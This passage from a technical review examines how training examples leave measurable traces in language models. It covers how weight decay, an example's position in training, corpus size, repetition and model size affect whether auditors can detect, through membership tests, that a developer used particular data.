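At half the average learning rate, this would take about 307,000 steps. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, so the last updates lose very little of their direct share before the run ends.

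Bordt and colleagues tested whether weight decay speeds up forgetting. They took their 124-million-parameter model just after it had trained on the leaked benchmark questions and continued training it with four different weight-decay settings. Higher settings closed the loss gap between leaked and held-out questions much sooner. The curve for the highest setting covers only 120 steps, while the curve for the lowest, 0.1, covers 62,500. In all four cases, the gap closed faster than the cumulative weight decay.

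The gap also closed without weight decay, so something else must contribute. Masking is unlikely to be the full explanation, because random differences largely average out over thousands of questions. Later updates probably also undo some of what the model learned from the leaked text.

Eichin and colleagues break down the effect of an update on a text's loss into three factors: the size of the update, how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights, and how closely the update's direction matches the direction that would lower the loss. An update in the opposite direction makes the text less likely, and one at right angles has almost no immediate effect. The updates that made the Pythia models forget often-repeated text tended to point in the opposite direction, as did weight decay. For rare text that the models could recite, the updates from other data were close to right angles on average,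 which may be why the text survived even though weight decay shrinks all updates equally.

### Estimates for large training runs

The cumulative weight decay depends only on the learning-rate schedule and the weight-decay setting, so Bordt and colleagues could calculate it for runs they had no budget to repeat.

| Model | Updates whose direct share falls to about zero by the end |
|---|---|
| GPT-3-style model with 124 million parameters | None; even the starting weights are still partly present |
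| OLMo-7B | The first 40% of training |
| Llama 3 405B, released by Meta in 2024 | The first 10% of training, assuming a weight decay of 0.1 |

They conclude that the two larger models have probably forgotten the data from those stretches. An auditor who knew a developer's settings could do the same calculation for any model trained with AdamW to see which parts of the run are least likely to have left a trace.

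The calculation is only a rough guide, because early data also affect later updates. Each update depends on the current weights, which earlier examples helped to shape, so an example's influence can survive in later updates after its own update has disappeared. If an early document makes a model slightly better at reading one file format, the model will make fewer errors on later files in that format and learn different things from them. When weight decay has removed the first update, the later ones will still be partly present because they are more recent.

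The estimates also assume that traces fade at least as fast as the cumulative weight decay. Bordt and colleagues tested this directly only in the 124-million-parameter model, and only with benchmark questions. In that model, the decay was a poor guide to the actual trace, since the accuracy advantage on leaked questions disappeared while the weights still contained part of every update. The calculation also leaves out whether the later data are new or repeated, which made a large difference in their experiments. An auditor therefore can't work out the rate of forgetting from the optimiser's settings alone.

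### A trace that more data can't erase

An early example can leave a permanent trace if it determines which of several possible solutions training reaches. Jagielski and colleagues built such a case with k-means clustering, a method that divides data into a fixed number of groups and places each group's centre at the average of its members. Their data came from three clusters, centred on −1, 0.03 and 1, but they allowed the model only two groups, so the middle cluster had to join one of the outer ones.

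Training began with ten points from each outer cluster, plus one extra point at −0.01 in some runs. It then continued with 100 new points from each of the three clusters.

Without the extra point, the two centres start close to −1 and 1. The middle cluster is slightly nearer to 1, so it joins the right-hand group, and the centres end up at about −1 and 0.5. The extra point lies just to the left of zero, so when it is included, it joins the left-hand group and pulls that centre to about −0.91. The middle cluster is then 0.94 from the left-hand centre and 0.97 from the right-hand one, so it joins the left-hand group, and the centres end up at about −0.5 and 1.

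Over 200 trials, a tester who looked at the final centres could tell with 97% accuracy whether the extra point had been present, with no false positives. The new data outnumbered the extra point 300 to 1, but they reinforced the grouping it had produced. The errors occurred when random variation in the data sent the middle cluster to the right anyway.

Large neural networks also have many possible solutions, so a similar effect could in principle preserve the trace of an early document. But the researchers chose the extra point's position so that it would change which solution the model reached, and they knew exactly which result to look for. They left open whether an auditor could use the same effect in a realistic model. The auditor would first need to know what the model would have looked like without the document.

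### Why the tester's knowledge matters

In the mean-estimation problem, the scatter exists only for a tester who doesn't know the later examples. Someone who knows them all, and their order, can calculate both possible final estimates and see which one matches. Jagielski and colleagues proved that the two estimates never become exactly equal. Each later step uses the same example for both estimates and multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. This factor is above zero for any learning rate below 0.5.

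In the earlier table, the gap for v = 1 after 1,000 steps is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹, far too small to notice against a scatter of 0.1. But a tester who can calculate both outcomes has no scatter, and double-precision arithmetic is accurate enough to tell them apart.

This is why the attacker who knew the data and the batch order could still identify examples that a small image classifier saw early in training, even after 95 epochs. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the attack's 3% error rate to small variations in how graphics processors carry out the same calculation.

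How much a model has forgotten therefore depends on what the tester knows. Research on differential privacy usually assumes a tester who, as Cebere and colleagues describe it, knows the model's design, its starting weights and all the training data except the example in question. In their analysis, the tester also knows the batches. With ordinary training, hardware variation would be such a tester's only obstacle. Deliberate noise would still hide the trace, because the tester can't predict it. But Cebere and colleagues point out that training a large network from scratch with this kind of noise typically gives either a weak privacy guarantee or a much less capable model.

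Most auditors will know something in between, and partial knowledge can still help a lot. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs when the reference was an otherwise identical run, 14 when it had trained on the official data in a different order, and 87 when it was the public checkpoint from before mid-training. The trace in the model was the same each time, but the weaker references showed less accurately what the model would have been like without the documents.

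An auditor who finds nothing with a distant reference can't tell whether the trace has decayed or is only masked. A closer reference could show which, as could training records complete enough to replay the run.

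## Do examples seen early leave weaker traces than examples seen late?

An auditor usually doesn't know when in a training run a developer might have used prohibited data. If early examples leave weaker traces, finding no trace of such data in the finished model is weaker evidence about the start of the run than about the end.

The effect of an example's position in training is hard to isolate because the amount of later training, the learning rate and the model's stage of development all change with it. In two experiments, researchers inserted texts at known points in a training run. Texts from the start of training became undetectable in one experiment, while early and late texts were about equally detectable at the end of the other. The experiments used different learning-rate schedules, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

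### Texts confined to one part of a run

The *Hubble* models come in pairs, each with a standard model trained on English web text and a perturbed model trained on nearly the same text in the same order. For the perturbed model, the researchers inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts between the ordinary documents. They randomly assigned each text a number of copies, usually 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256, and the texts with no copies are the non-members. Before training, they removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the chosen texts and would have made the copy counts wrong. The main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, so they also allow comparisons between corpus sizes.

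In the main perturbed models, the copies appear throughout the run. The researchers trained six more models, each with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, in which the copies appear only in the first half, the second half or a single quarter of the run.

When all the copies were in the first quarter of training, the researchers' tests detected no memorisation of the texts in the final model. Earlier checkpoints showed that the model forgot the texts once it stopped seeing them. When all the copies were in the last quarter, the final model had memorised more of the material, and could recite more of it, than the model that saw the copies throughout.

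Depending on the type of text, the tests measured the average log-likelihood of a passage, checked whether the model preferred the correct answer to a test question, or checked whether it could fill in the missing details of a biography. The researchers describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorised, so a more sensitive test might still find a faint trace of a text that appeared once in the first quarter. The result is more striking for texts with dozens or hundreds of copies, because simple tests easily detect that much repetition when the copies are spread throughout training.

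Confining the copies to one quarter also packs them four times as densely, so the comparison with the main model mixes the effects of timing and density. Bordt and colleagues found that concentrated copies raised accuracy less than evenly spread ones, even near the end of training. It is unclear why the opposite happened here. Comparing the first quarter with the last avoids mixing the two effects, because the copies were equally dense in both.

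The late texts left the stronger trace even though the model trained on them at a much lower learning rate. In these runs, the rate rose to 0.0004 over the first 5% of training, then fell along a cosine curve to 0.00004. It was still at about 90% of its peak at the end of the first quarter of training, but at about 25% by the start of the last quarter. Each late copy therefore changed the weights less, but far less training followed it.

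Weight decay can't fully explain why traces of the early texts vanished. The setting was 0.1, and if the optimiser applied it as AdamW does, updates from the first quarter of training would have kept 35% to 53% of their direct contribution to the final weights. Later training must have masked or undone most of what remained.

### Re-running a training stage with documents swapped in

Banaei and colleagues studied a later part of training. They took the public checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B from which the Allen Institute had started mid-training, and reran the 50-billion-token stage. The original stage consisted of 23,852 updates, each on 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens. A random seed (a number that determines a program's random choices) had fixed the order of the chunks, so the researchers could reconstruct it. They trained their model on the same chunks in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of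 them with documents of their own.

The Allen Institute had already released the model from its original run. That model was trained on the same data except at the replaced positions, so it is almost exactly what the new model would have been without the inserted documents. Researchers call this kind of comparison a counterfactual, and an auditor would rarely have one this close.

The documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, came in 7,814 pairs. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths, and were about equally easy for the starting checkpoint to predict. The researchers inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, and held out the other. The main results use 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared only once. For documents that were supposed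 to be new to the model, the researchers replaced any candidate that shared a passage of 40 or more words with the earlier training data.

They measured the trace with two subtractions:

gain(d) = L_with(d) − L_without(d)

trace = average over all pairs of [gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out document)]

Here L_with is a document's log-likelihood under the new model, and L_without is its log-likelihood under the original model. The first subtraction is the usual comparison with a reference model. The second subtraction corrects for what the new model learned from the other insertions.

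This second correction was large. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, and the new model became better at predicting arXiv papers in general. Its predictions improved by 0.042 nats per token on papers it had never seen and by about 0.065 on inserted papers, so only about 0.023 came from training on the particular paper. An auditor who skipped this correction would have overestimated the trace almost threefold and wrongly detected papers that the developer never used.

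Across the 4,832 pairs, the average trace at the end of the stage was 0.0221 nats per token. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

### Why early and late documents ended up equal

Banaei and colleagues compared each document's trace in the final checkpoint with when they had inserted the document, and found almost no sign of forgetting. Among documents inserted in the first 90% of the stage, the final trace was only 0.00036 nats per token larger for every 1,000 updates that insertion was delayed. Someone with only the finished model could easily conclude that a single exposure survives tens of billions of tokens of further training.

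In the earlier checkpoints, however, the trace faded as training continued. The new run saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, and the researchers measured the trace in all of them. Until the model reached a document, the document's trace was within 0.0011 of zero, which confirms that the coin flips had produced comparable groups. The trace then jumped and began to shrink. On average, 68% of the measured peak was left after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, and 39% after 4,000 to 6,000.

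Early and late documents looked alike at the end because two differences cancelled out.

| When the model saw the document | Measured peak (nats per token) | Share kept to the end | Trace at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.0843 × 0.21 = 0.0177 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.0217 × 0.82 = 0.0178 |

The early documents initially left traces almost four times as large as the late documents did, but later training removed most of that effect, while the late documents' smaller traces had little time to fade. Since the average for all documents was 0.0221, those in the middle of the stage must have ended with slightly stronger traces than either group.

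The falling learning rate contributed to both differences. It declined linearly to zero, averaging about 91% of its starting value for the early group and 9% for the late group. A document seen at a low rate changes the weights less, but later updates are even smaller, so they do less to disturb what the model has learned. Jagielski and colleagues saw the same protection in their ImageNet runs after a sudden drop in the learning rate.

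The learning rate differed about tenfold between the two groups, but the measured peaks differed only fourfold. This may be partly because the first measurement came, on average, about 500 updates after a document was inserted. Early documents were followed by larger updates, so they had probably lost more of their true peak by then. The data in the surrounding batches may also have mattered, and the experiment can't separate its effect from the learning rate's.

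Because of the cancellation, an auditor who finds equal traces at the end of training cannot conclude that none have faded. Saved checkpoints can help, because the trace of an early document was nearly five times as strong in the first checkpoint after the model saw it as in the final model.

### What a different schedule would change

Banaei and colleagues warn that the cancellation depends on their learning-rate schedule. Suppose the learning rate had stayed constant and every document's trace had peaked at an invented 0.05 nats per token. If early documents still kept 21% of that and late ones 82%, the final traces would be 0.0105 and 0.041, and the late documents would stand out clearly. The real gap would probably be smaller, because late documents would lose more of their trace if the updates after them didn't shrink.

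The *Hubble* runs fall between these two cases. Their learning rate declined, but never below a tenth of its peak, so the models could still learn a good deal from late texts. Traces of early texts also had longer to fade than in the OLMo 2 re-run. At least 36,000 updates followed the texts in the first quarter of *Hubble*'s training, while fewer than 24,000 followed even the earliest documents in the OLMo 2 re-run. Both experiments used about 2.1 million tokens per update, so the counts are comparable.

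The models also started from different points in training. *Hubble*'s models began with random weights, so the first quarter of their training covers the period when a model learns basic language. OLMo 2 1B had already trained on 4 trillion tokens before the re-run, so documents seen "early" in the re-run came late in the model's training overall. The re-run therefore can't show what would have happened to a document seen at the start of pretraining.

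A low learning rate may have a different effect on text repeated many times. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares a constant learning rate with schedules that begin lowering it at different points. The earlier the decline began, the fewer times a developer could repeat the same high-quality data before the model's loss on held-out text rose. One possible explanation in the paper is that updates are less noisy at a low rate, so the model fits repeated text more closely.

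If so, a falling rate would weaken the trace of a document seen once but could strengthen the trace of one seen dozens of times. This might partly explain why *Hubble*'s heavily repeated texts were so well memorised in the last quarter. The evidence is indirect, though, because the repetition study measured overfitting, not membership.

Recency also matters in fine-tuning. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) inserted canaries with secret codes into the fine-tuning data of several models. In one set-up, the models learned to rewrite emails, and each canary was an email with a four-digit code. Because they appeared very late in fine-tuning, some canaries with few copies had higher exposure scores than canaries with many more copies.

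The same experiments show that a canary's score can depend on the other canaries in the data, so auditors should be careful when comparing them. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, canaries that appeared twice were detectable when others had up to 64 copies. When every canary appeared only twice, their scores fell to the level expected without training on them. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that adding canaries earlier in training can change the scores of others whose number and position stay the same. A late canary might therefore score well partly because the model has already learned from earlier ones what such records look like. A data owner who tests canaries in advance should use the whole planned set, because testing a few separately could be misleading about how strong their traces will be.

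### Training order as a faint record

The effect of order is much weaker for ordinary training text than for text that researchers insert, but it still appears in averages over many texts. Models are more likely to memorise data that they see later in training, which *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls palimpsestic memorisation, after manuscripts that were scraped clean and written over but still faintly show the older writing. The paper uses the correlation between the order of the training texts and the likelihood a model assigns to them to test whether one model derives from another.

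Potts, who also worked on that paper, shows this pattern partway through a run. At step 80,000, the model's average loss was lowest on text from step 75,000 and progressively higher on text from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It was slightly higher still on text from step 100,000, which the model had not yet seen.

The curves are averages, and they lie close together. Individual texts differ in predictability by much more than the gap between the curves, so an auditor can't tell from a document's score alone when the model saw it. But an auditor can expect a collection from early in the run to be harder to detect than one from the end, other things being equal.

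The Pythia results of Lesci and colleagues suggest the same two tendencies as the OLMo 2 re-run. Potts reads their plots as showing that the earliest batches had the strongest immediate effect, at every model size from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, while later batches left more durable traces. These tendencies nearly cancelled out in OLMo 2's mid-training, but in the losses that Potts plots, later text had a large enough advantage that the losses still reflected the training order.

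Potts also finds a hint of the pattern in an older experiment by Tirumala and colleagues, who injected a batch of text at epoch 14, 39 or 63 in separate training runs of a small model. In their plot, the most recently injected batch stayed slightly ahead of the others for some time, although they concluded that the timing made no difference.

### Studies that found no effect, or the opposite one

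The main evidence against an effect of order comes from Pythia's developers, who found in 2023 that the sequences their models could recite were spread evenly across the training run. The number of recitable sequences varied across the run roughly as it would if each sequence had the same small chance of being memorised. The developers had predicted that models would memorise more of the data that came late in training.

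The strict word-for-word standard, which hides small changes in probability, is a more likely reason the developers missed the effect than their choice of text. Potts first suspected the text because the developers had tested only the first 64 tokens of each training sequence, and he thought openings might be too repetitive to show any influence of order. But his colleague Jing Huang pointed out that the ordering effect is stronger at the start of a sequence.

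The Pythia paper's lead author now accepts that order matters. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that work with more refined methods confirmed the original prediction, but that repetition and recency don't fully determine what a model memorises. They cite a 2024 finding that models absorb new sequences most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through training, even though they have more unused capacity before that, possibly because a model doesn't yet know enough language at the start to store a passage accurately. What else the model is learning at that point may also matter.

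Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, reported high memorisation both early in training and at the very end. They took about 1.2 million document openings from the training data of the first-generation OLMo 7B. They gave 112 checkpoints the first 32 tokens of each opening and counted how often the model produced the next 32 exactly. The final model completed 26,423 of the openings exactly, or 2.2%. The model had first done so for half of these within the first 6% of training.

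The study didn't record when the model trained on each document, so this isn't strong evidence that early examples leave the deepest traces. If the training order was random, the model had reached only about 6% of the sampled documents by that point. It could probably complete many of the others before it saw them, because they used common wording or had near-copies elsewhere in the corpus. For example, one text the researchers followed through training is generic marketing copy about building a trusted client base. The study measured when the model became able to recite a text, which may have little to do with when it trained on that text.

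Leybzon and Kervadec's other findings fit this explanation. The first trained checkpoint, less than 1% of the way through the run, could reproduce 3,096 of the openings, and the final model could still reproduce 94% of those. They call these texts "crystallised". Texts that are easy to complete after so little training would tend to stay easy, whether or not they appeared early in the training data.

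Many texts also went in and out of memory repeatedly. The most common number of separate periods in which the model could recite a text was one, but most texts had between 15 and 20. The corpus contained few exact repeats, so the model can't have relearned most of these texts by seeing them again each time. Much of the variation probably arose because small changes in probability can flip the result of a word-for-word test. In some cases, though, the model's continuation changed completely before the original one returned, and the researchers could not explain why.

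The high memorisation at the end depends on how the researchers selected the texts. Their main analysis covered only texts that the model could recite at the final checkpoint, and it could recite 4,177 more of these there than at the previous checkpoint. When they instead selected texts that the model could recite three-quarters of the way through the run, a similar spike appeared at that checkpoint. The model could newly recite 4,722 texts there, and by the next checkpoint it could no longer recite 4,538. The final spike therefore can't show that the last data in the run left especially strong traces.

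In a newer Pythia study, Eichin and colleagues also found differences early in training between sequences that the final model could recite and sequences that it couldn't. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two groups' losses had separated by step 256 for frequently repeated sequences and by step 1,000 for rare ones, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top guess was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the sequences it would eventually recite, nearly double the share in the comparison groups.

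Exposure could explain the early separation of the repeated sequences only if they had a very large number of copies. Step 256 is about 0.2% of the way through the run, so in a random order a text would need more than 500 copies to appear once, on average, by that step. The model also saw copies later, and other training data tended to undo what it had learned about these sequences, so its final memory of them probably depended on the later copies too.

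The rare sequences had at most five copies in the corpus, and in a random order, a text with five copies would have about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 1% of training. Most of the rare sequences probably hadn't appeared when their losses began to separate, which suggests they were easier for the model from the start or resembled other common text. Eichin and colleagues measured how the model would respond to each sequence by adding it to a simulated update at every checkpoint. They didn't vary when the sequence appeared in the real run, so their results can't show whether early placement leaves a stronger trace.

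### What remains uncertain

These differences in measurement explain most of the conflict. The studies that seem to show that early text leaves a stronger trace measured when the model became able to recite a text, and selected texts by whether a particular checkpoint could recite them. *Hubble* and the OLMo 2 re-run randomised which texts the model saw and showed them at known points in training, so they are much better evidence about the effect of position. Neither found that early text leaves a stronger trace in the finished model.

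These experiments do not establish how much weaker the traces of early text are. *Hubble*'s timing runs used only 1-billion-parameter models, and the OLMo 2 re-run covered a single stage of one model of about the same size. In both experiments, the learning rate and the amount of later training also changed with the text's position. To control for both, researchers could insert the same texts at several points under a constant learning rate, then measure each trace after the same number of further updates. Any remaining difference would come from the model's stage of development or from the surrounding data.

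The disagreement has led to conflicting privacy advice. Leybzon and Kervadec tentatively recommended that developers put sensitive data in the middle of training, but noted that only a randomised experiment could confirm this. *Hubble* recommends putting it early. An auditor who finds sensitive data near the start of a training log therefore shouldn't treat its position as a sign of evasion, because the developer may have been following published advice on protecting personal information.

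The data's position in training affects how the auditor should read a test of the finished model. If the log or other evidence suggests that the developer used the data early, the auditor would do better to ask for a checkpoint from soon after that point. If no such checkpoint exists, a small model trained on the same schedule could at least indicate how large a trace to expect.

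## How far does a larger corpus dilute the trace?

Developers of leading models train on trillions of tokens, so a prohibited dataset may make up only a tiny share of the corpus. That share is a poor guide to the strength of the trace, which probably depends more on how many copies of each document the corpus contains and how much training follows them. "Dilution" can mean a change in any of these three factors.

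In this invented example, a developer uses a prohibited collection of 100 million tokens in four ways. The copies appear at random points in the training run unless the table gives a position.

| Use of the collection | Corpus (tokens) | Copies of each document | Share of corpus | Average training after the last copy (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1 trillion | 1 | 0.01% | 500 billion |
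| Once | 5 trillion | 1 | 0.002% | 2.5 trillion |
| Five times | 5 trillion | 5 | 0.01% | 830 billion |
| Once, in the last 1% of the run | 5 trillion | 1 | 0.002% | 25 billion |

A text that makes up 0.01% of the training data can appear there once or five times. Moving a single pass over the text to the end of the run leaves its share unchanged but cuts the training that follows it by 99%.

A document's share of the corpus probably has little direct effect on its trace, because each update depends on the current batch and the current weights. A small share usually goes with a weak trace because the corpus contains few copies of the document, the model trains on a lot of other data, or both.

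### The same texts in a corpus five times larger

The main *Hubble* experiment inserted the same texts, with the same numbers of copies, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The inserted texts came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. On nearly every task, memorisation in models with 8 billion parameters rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger.

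The comparison holds the number of copies constant, but it changes both their share of the corpus and the amount of later training. It also spaces the copies further apart. Sixteen copies are on average about 6 billion tokens apart in the smaller corpus and 31 billion in the larger one, so each copy's trace has longer to fade before the next copy reinforces it. Later training is the more likely cause of the weaker memorisation, because it was enough to remove the accuracy gap in the forgetting experiments of Bordt and colleagues, where the model saw no more copies during that training.

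The researchers conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. If this were exactly right, five times as many copies in the larger corpus would leave an equally strong trace. The experiment supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish this exact ratio.

They also ran membership tests on the models trained on 500 billion tokens. The table shows AUCs for a test that uses only the model's loss, applied to passages from little-read books. The middle row gives results for a control model that never trained on the inserted texts.

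| Copies of each passage | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 8 billion parameters, without the texts | 0.522 | 0.486 | 0.495 | 0.540 | 0.545 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.520 | 0.504 | 0.552 | 0.730 | 0.999 |

The control should score 0.5 everywhere, so its departures from 0.5 show how much chance differences between the groups of passages can shift a score. The 0.539 for one copy is within the control's range, so it is not clear evidence of a trace. At sixteen copies the signal is unmistakable, and at sixty-four the test separates members from non-members almost perfectly. Some texts need fewer copies. On invented biographies, the larger model's AUC was already 0.652 for four copies and 0.897 for sixteen.

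Dilution alone may not explain the low scores at one and four copies, because a test without a reference model is weak to begin with. In the OLMo 2 re-run, Banaei and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.519 from the loss on documents seen once, but 0.767 when they subtracted the score of a nearly identical model that hadn't seen them. *Hubble* gives no AUCs for the models trained on 100 billion tokens, so its membership results don't show how much the larger corpus weakened detection.

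### More tokens, with everything else fixed

Bordt and colleagues scattered copies of leaked benchmark questions throughout training. They varied the number of training tokens but kept the model and the number of copies the same. For their 124-million-parameter model and twelve copies of each question, the accuracy gap between leaked and held-out questions was 18 percentage points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. At fifteen times the Chinchilla-optimal number, they could no longer detect a gap.

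The decline may not begin immediately. At the Chinchilla amount, the same model's gap for twelve copies was about 15 points, slightly smaller than at twice that amount. These results can't show that a membership test would fail, because accuracy can miss a remaining trace.

Adding data weakens membership tests in fine-tuning too. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 250,000 examples, the AUC of a loss test fell from 0.583 to 0.542. A stronger test compares how much fine-tuning raised and lowered probabilities at the tokens the model gets wrong. Its AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.724. Even on the largest training set, the stronger test did much better than the loss test did on the smallest, so a better test can sometimes more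 than make up for the effect of added data.

### What each extra copy adds

Banaei and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by inserting arXiv papers into OLMo 2's mid-training between 1 and 32 times. The average trace grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. The power law they fitted had an exponent of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.04).

| Copies of each paper | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
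|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trace (nats per token) | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.159 |
| Average trace divided by its standard deviation | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 2.21 |
| Papers detected at 1% false positives | 6% | 14% | 41% | 79% |

With 32 copies, the trace reached 0.726 nats per token, meaning the tokens became about twice as probable. The effect showed no sign of levelling off.

Adding copies of a paper increases the average trace more than it improves detection, because the trace also varies more between papers. Eight copies left an average trace about seven times as large as one copy did, but the ratio of that average to the standard deviation across papers rose less than fourfold.

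The detection rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs of papers at each level of repetition, so one or two unusually high-scoring non-members determined the threshold. Even a rate of 79% gives weak evidence about a single paper if members are rare. At that rate, 81% of flagged papers would be members if one candidate in 20 were a member, but only 13% if one in 500 were.

The number of passes over a prohibited dataset can therefore greatly affect what an auditor can detect. If a developer used the dataset once, the auditor may be unable to identify individual documents and may have to rely on evidence from the whole collection. In this experiment, eight passes were enough to detect most documents individually. Each repetition makes the use easier to detect, and a developer has some reason to repeat a small specialised dataset because one pass over it contributes very little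 to a long training run.

But the copies in this experiment all fell within 50 billion tokens of the end of training. If a developer spread eight epochs over several trillion tokens, the traces of the early passes would have much longer to fade, and the combined trace of all eight could be well below eight times that of one recent pass. Banaei and colleagues also had an almost ideal reference model.

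An auditor should also count copies from other sources. A document that the developer used once may appear on hundreds of web pages. The extra copies strengthen the trace but make it harder to show that the prohibited dataset was the source.

### Does the spacing of copies matter?

Bordt and colleagues found that models remember evenly spread copies best. They did this by comparing questions whose copies happened to fall at different random positions, after averaging over several levels of repetition. Questions whose copies fell mostly near the start showed the smallest accuracy gap, as we would expect from forgetting.

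In the OLMo 2 re-run, which tested spacing more directly, spreading copies out strengthened the trace only slightly, if at all. Four copies packed into 1% of the run, or about 240 updates, left an average trace of 0.076 nats per token, compared with 0.080 for four copies spread over the whole stage. The packed group had only 60 pairs, so the difference could easily be chance. In *Hubble*, copies concentrated in the last quarter of training left a stronger trace than evenly spread ones.

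Several shuffled epochs have a clear advantage over a single early burst because some of the copies come late, when little training remains to erase their traces. Even so, an auditor can't assume that evenly spaced copies are always easier to detect.

### Why larger models push the other way

Larger models retain more of their training data, so increasing model size can offset the dilution from a larger corpus. In the *Hubble* results for little-read books, the 8-billion-parameter model needed only about a quarter as many copies as the 1-billion-parameter model to reach the same AUC (4 copies rather than 16, and 16 rather than 64). The ratio was roughly the same for biographies. Bordt and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens. Four copies produced an accuracy gap of 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and 20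 points in one with 1.6 billion.

When they increased model size and data together, keeping to 20 tokens per parameter, the gap followed no single pattern.

| Parameters | 124 million | 350 million | 774 million | 1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out questions | 42% | 45% | 49% | 52% |
| Gap with 4 copies (points) | 6 | 11 | 16 | 16 |
| Gap with 12 copies (points) | 15 | 25 | 32 | 30 |
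| Gap with 144 copies (points) | 54 | 51 | 47 | 43 |

The gap in the last row falls because accuracy on the held-out questions rose with model size, while all four models already answered about 95% of the most repeated questions correctly. The fall doesn't mean that larger models remembered less. With four copies, where accuracy could still improve, the gap grew and then levelled off. A developer who increases the model and the corpus in step may therefore dilute the trace very little.

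Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, offer an explanation based on limited storage. They trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. With real text, models memorised individual examples until they approached this limit, then relied more on patterns that many examples share.

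If the same limit applies to OLMo 2 1B, its billion parameters can store about 3.6 billion bits. Divided evenly over 4 trillion training tokens, that is 0.0009 bits, or 0.0006 nats, per token. Banaei and colleagues found an average trace of 0.0221 nats per token for documents seen once in mid-training, more than 30 times as much. The two measures are not quite the same, but the comparison suggests that the model couldn't keep a trace this strong for everything it was trained on. Recent or repeated documents can still leave much stronger traces than the average document.

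Morris and colleagues also fitted a curve that uses the ratio of data to capacity to predict how well a loss test works. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are members with the share of members that are flagged. Guessing gives 0.5 in their tests. They checked the curve on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using sequences of 64 tokens.

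| Distinct training sequences | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Measured F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 76.8 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 170.7 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The test already performed close to chance at 7 tokens per parameter. They predict that it can't detect an average example at 100 or more tokens per parameter, a ratio they consider typical of current models. This agrees with the chance-level scores that Wang and colleagues found for text that Pythia models had seen at most once.

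The prediction covers only a loss test on an average example from a corpus without duplicates. A test can still work beyond 100 tokens per parameter. OLMo 2 1B was trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter, and Banaei and colleagues still obtained an AUC of 0.767 for documents that appeared once in its training data, because they had a close reference and the exposures were recent.

### From these experiments to frontier training runs

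The controlled experiments use small corpora by current standards. *Hubble*'s larger corpus has 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion, 30 times as many. Bordt and colleagues used at most 40 billion tokens for the models they trained from scratch.

The difference looks smaller relative to model size, at least for the largest models. *Hubble*'s 8-billion-parameter model saw about 60 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 1,900 per parameter for the 8-billion version and 37 for the 405-billion version. If this ratio determined how much of a trace survives, dilution would be far worse than in *Hubble* for the small Llama model and no worse for the large one. The matching forgetting curves of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B give this idea some support, but no controlled experiment has tested it at hundreds of billions of parameters.

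Evidence from longer runs is mostly observational. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted exact copies of sentences from six well-known novels in the pretraining data of OLMo 2 and Pythia. The loss test on OLMo 2 1B gave an AUC of 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99, and 0.57 for 100 to 999. These differences are within the margin of error, so hundreds of copies had no visible effect. For 12 famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, the AUC was 0.83.

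Famous lines may be easy to predict for reasons other than how often a model saw them, such as the many texts that allude to them. To separate the effect of exposure from that of the sentence itself, Nik Khah compared an OLMo 2 model's loss on each ordinary sentence with that of a Pythia model of similar size. The model that had seen a sentence more often tended to predict it slightly better, but at 7 billion parameters the difference in exposure explained less than 1% of the variation.

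These results seem much worse for an auditor than *Hubble*'s near-perfect score at 64 copies. The larger corpus may partly explain this, but the sentences were also only 10 to 16 words long, and the AUCs came from a test without a reference model. Length matters even with a very good reference. Banaei and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.587 from the first 16 tokens of long arXiv papers and 0.726 from the first 4,096.

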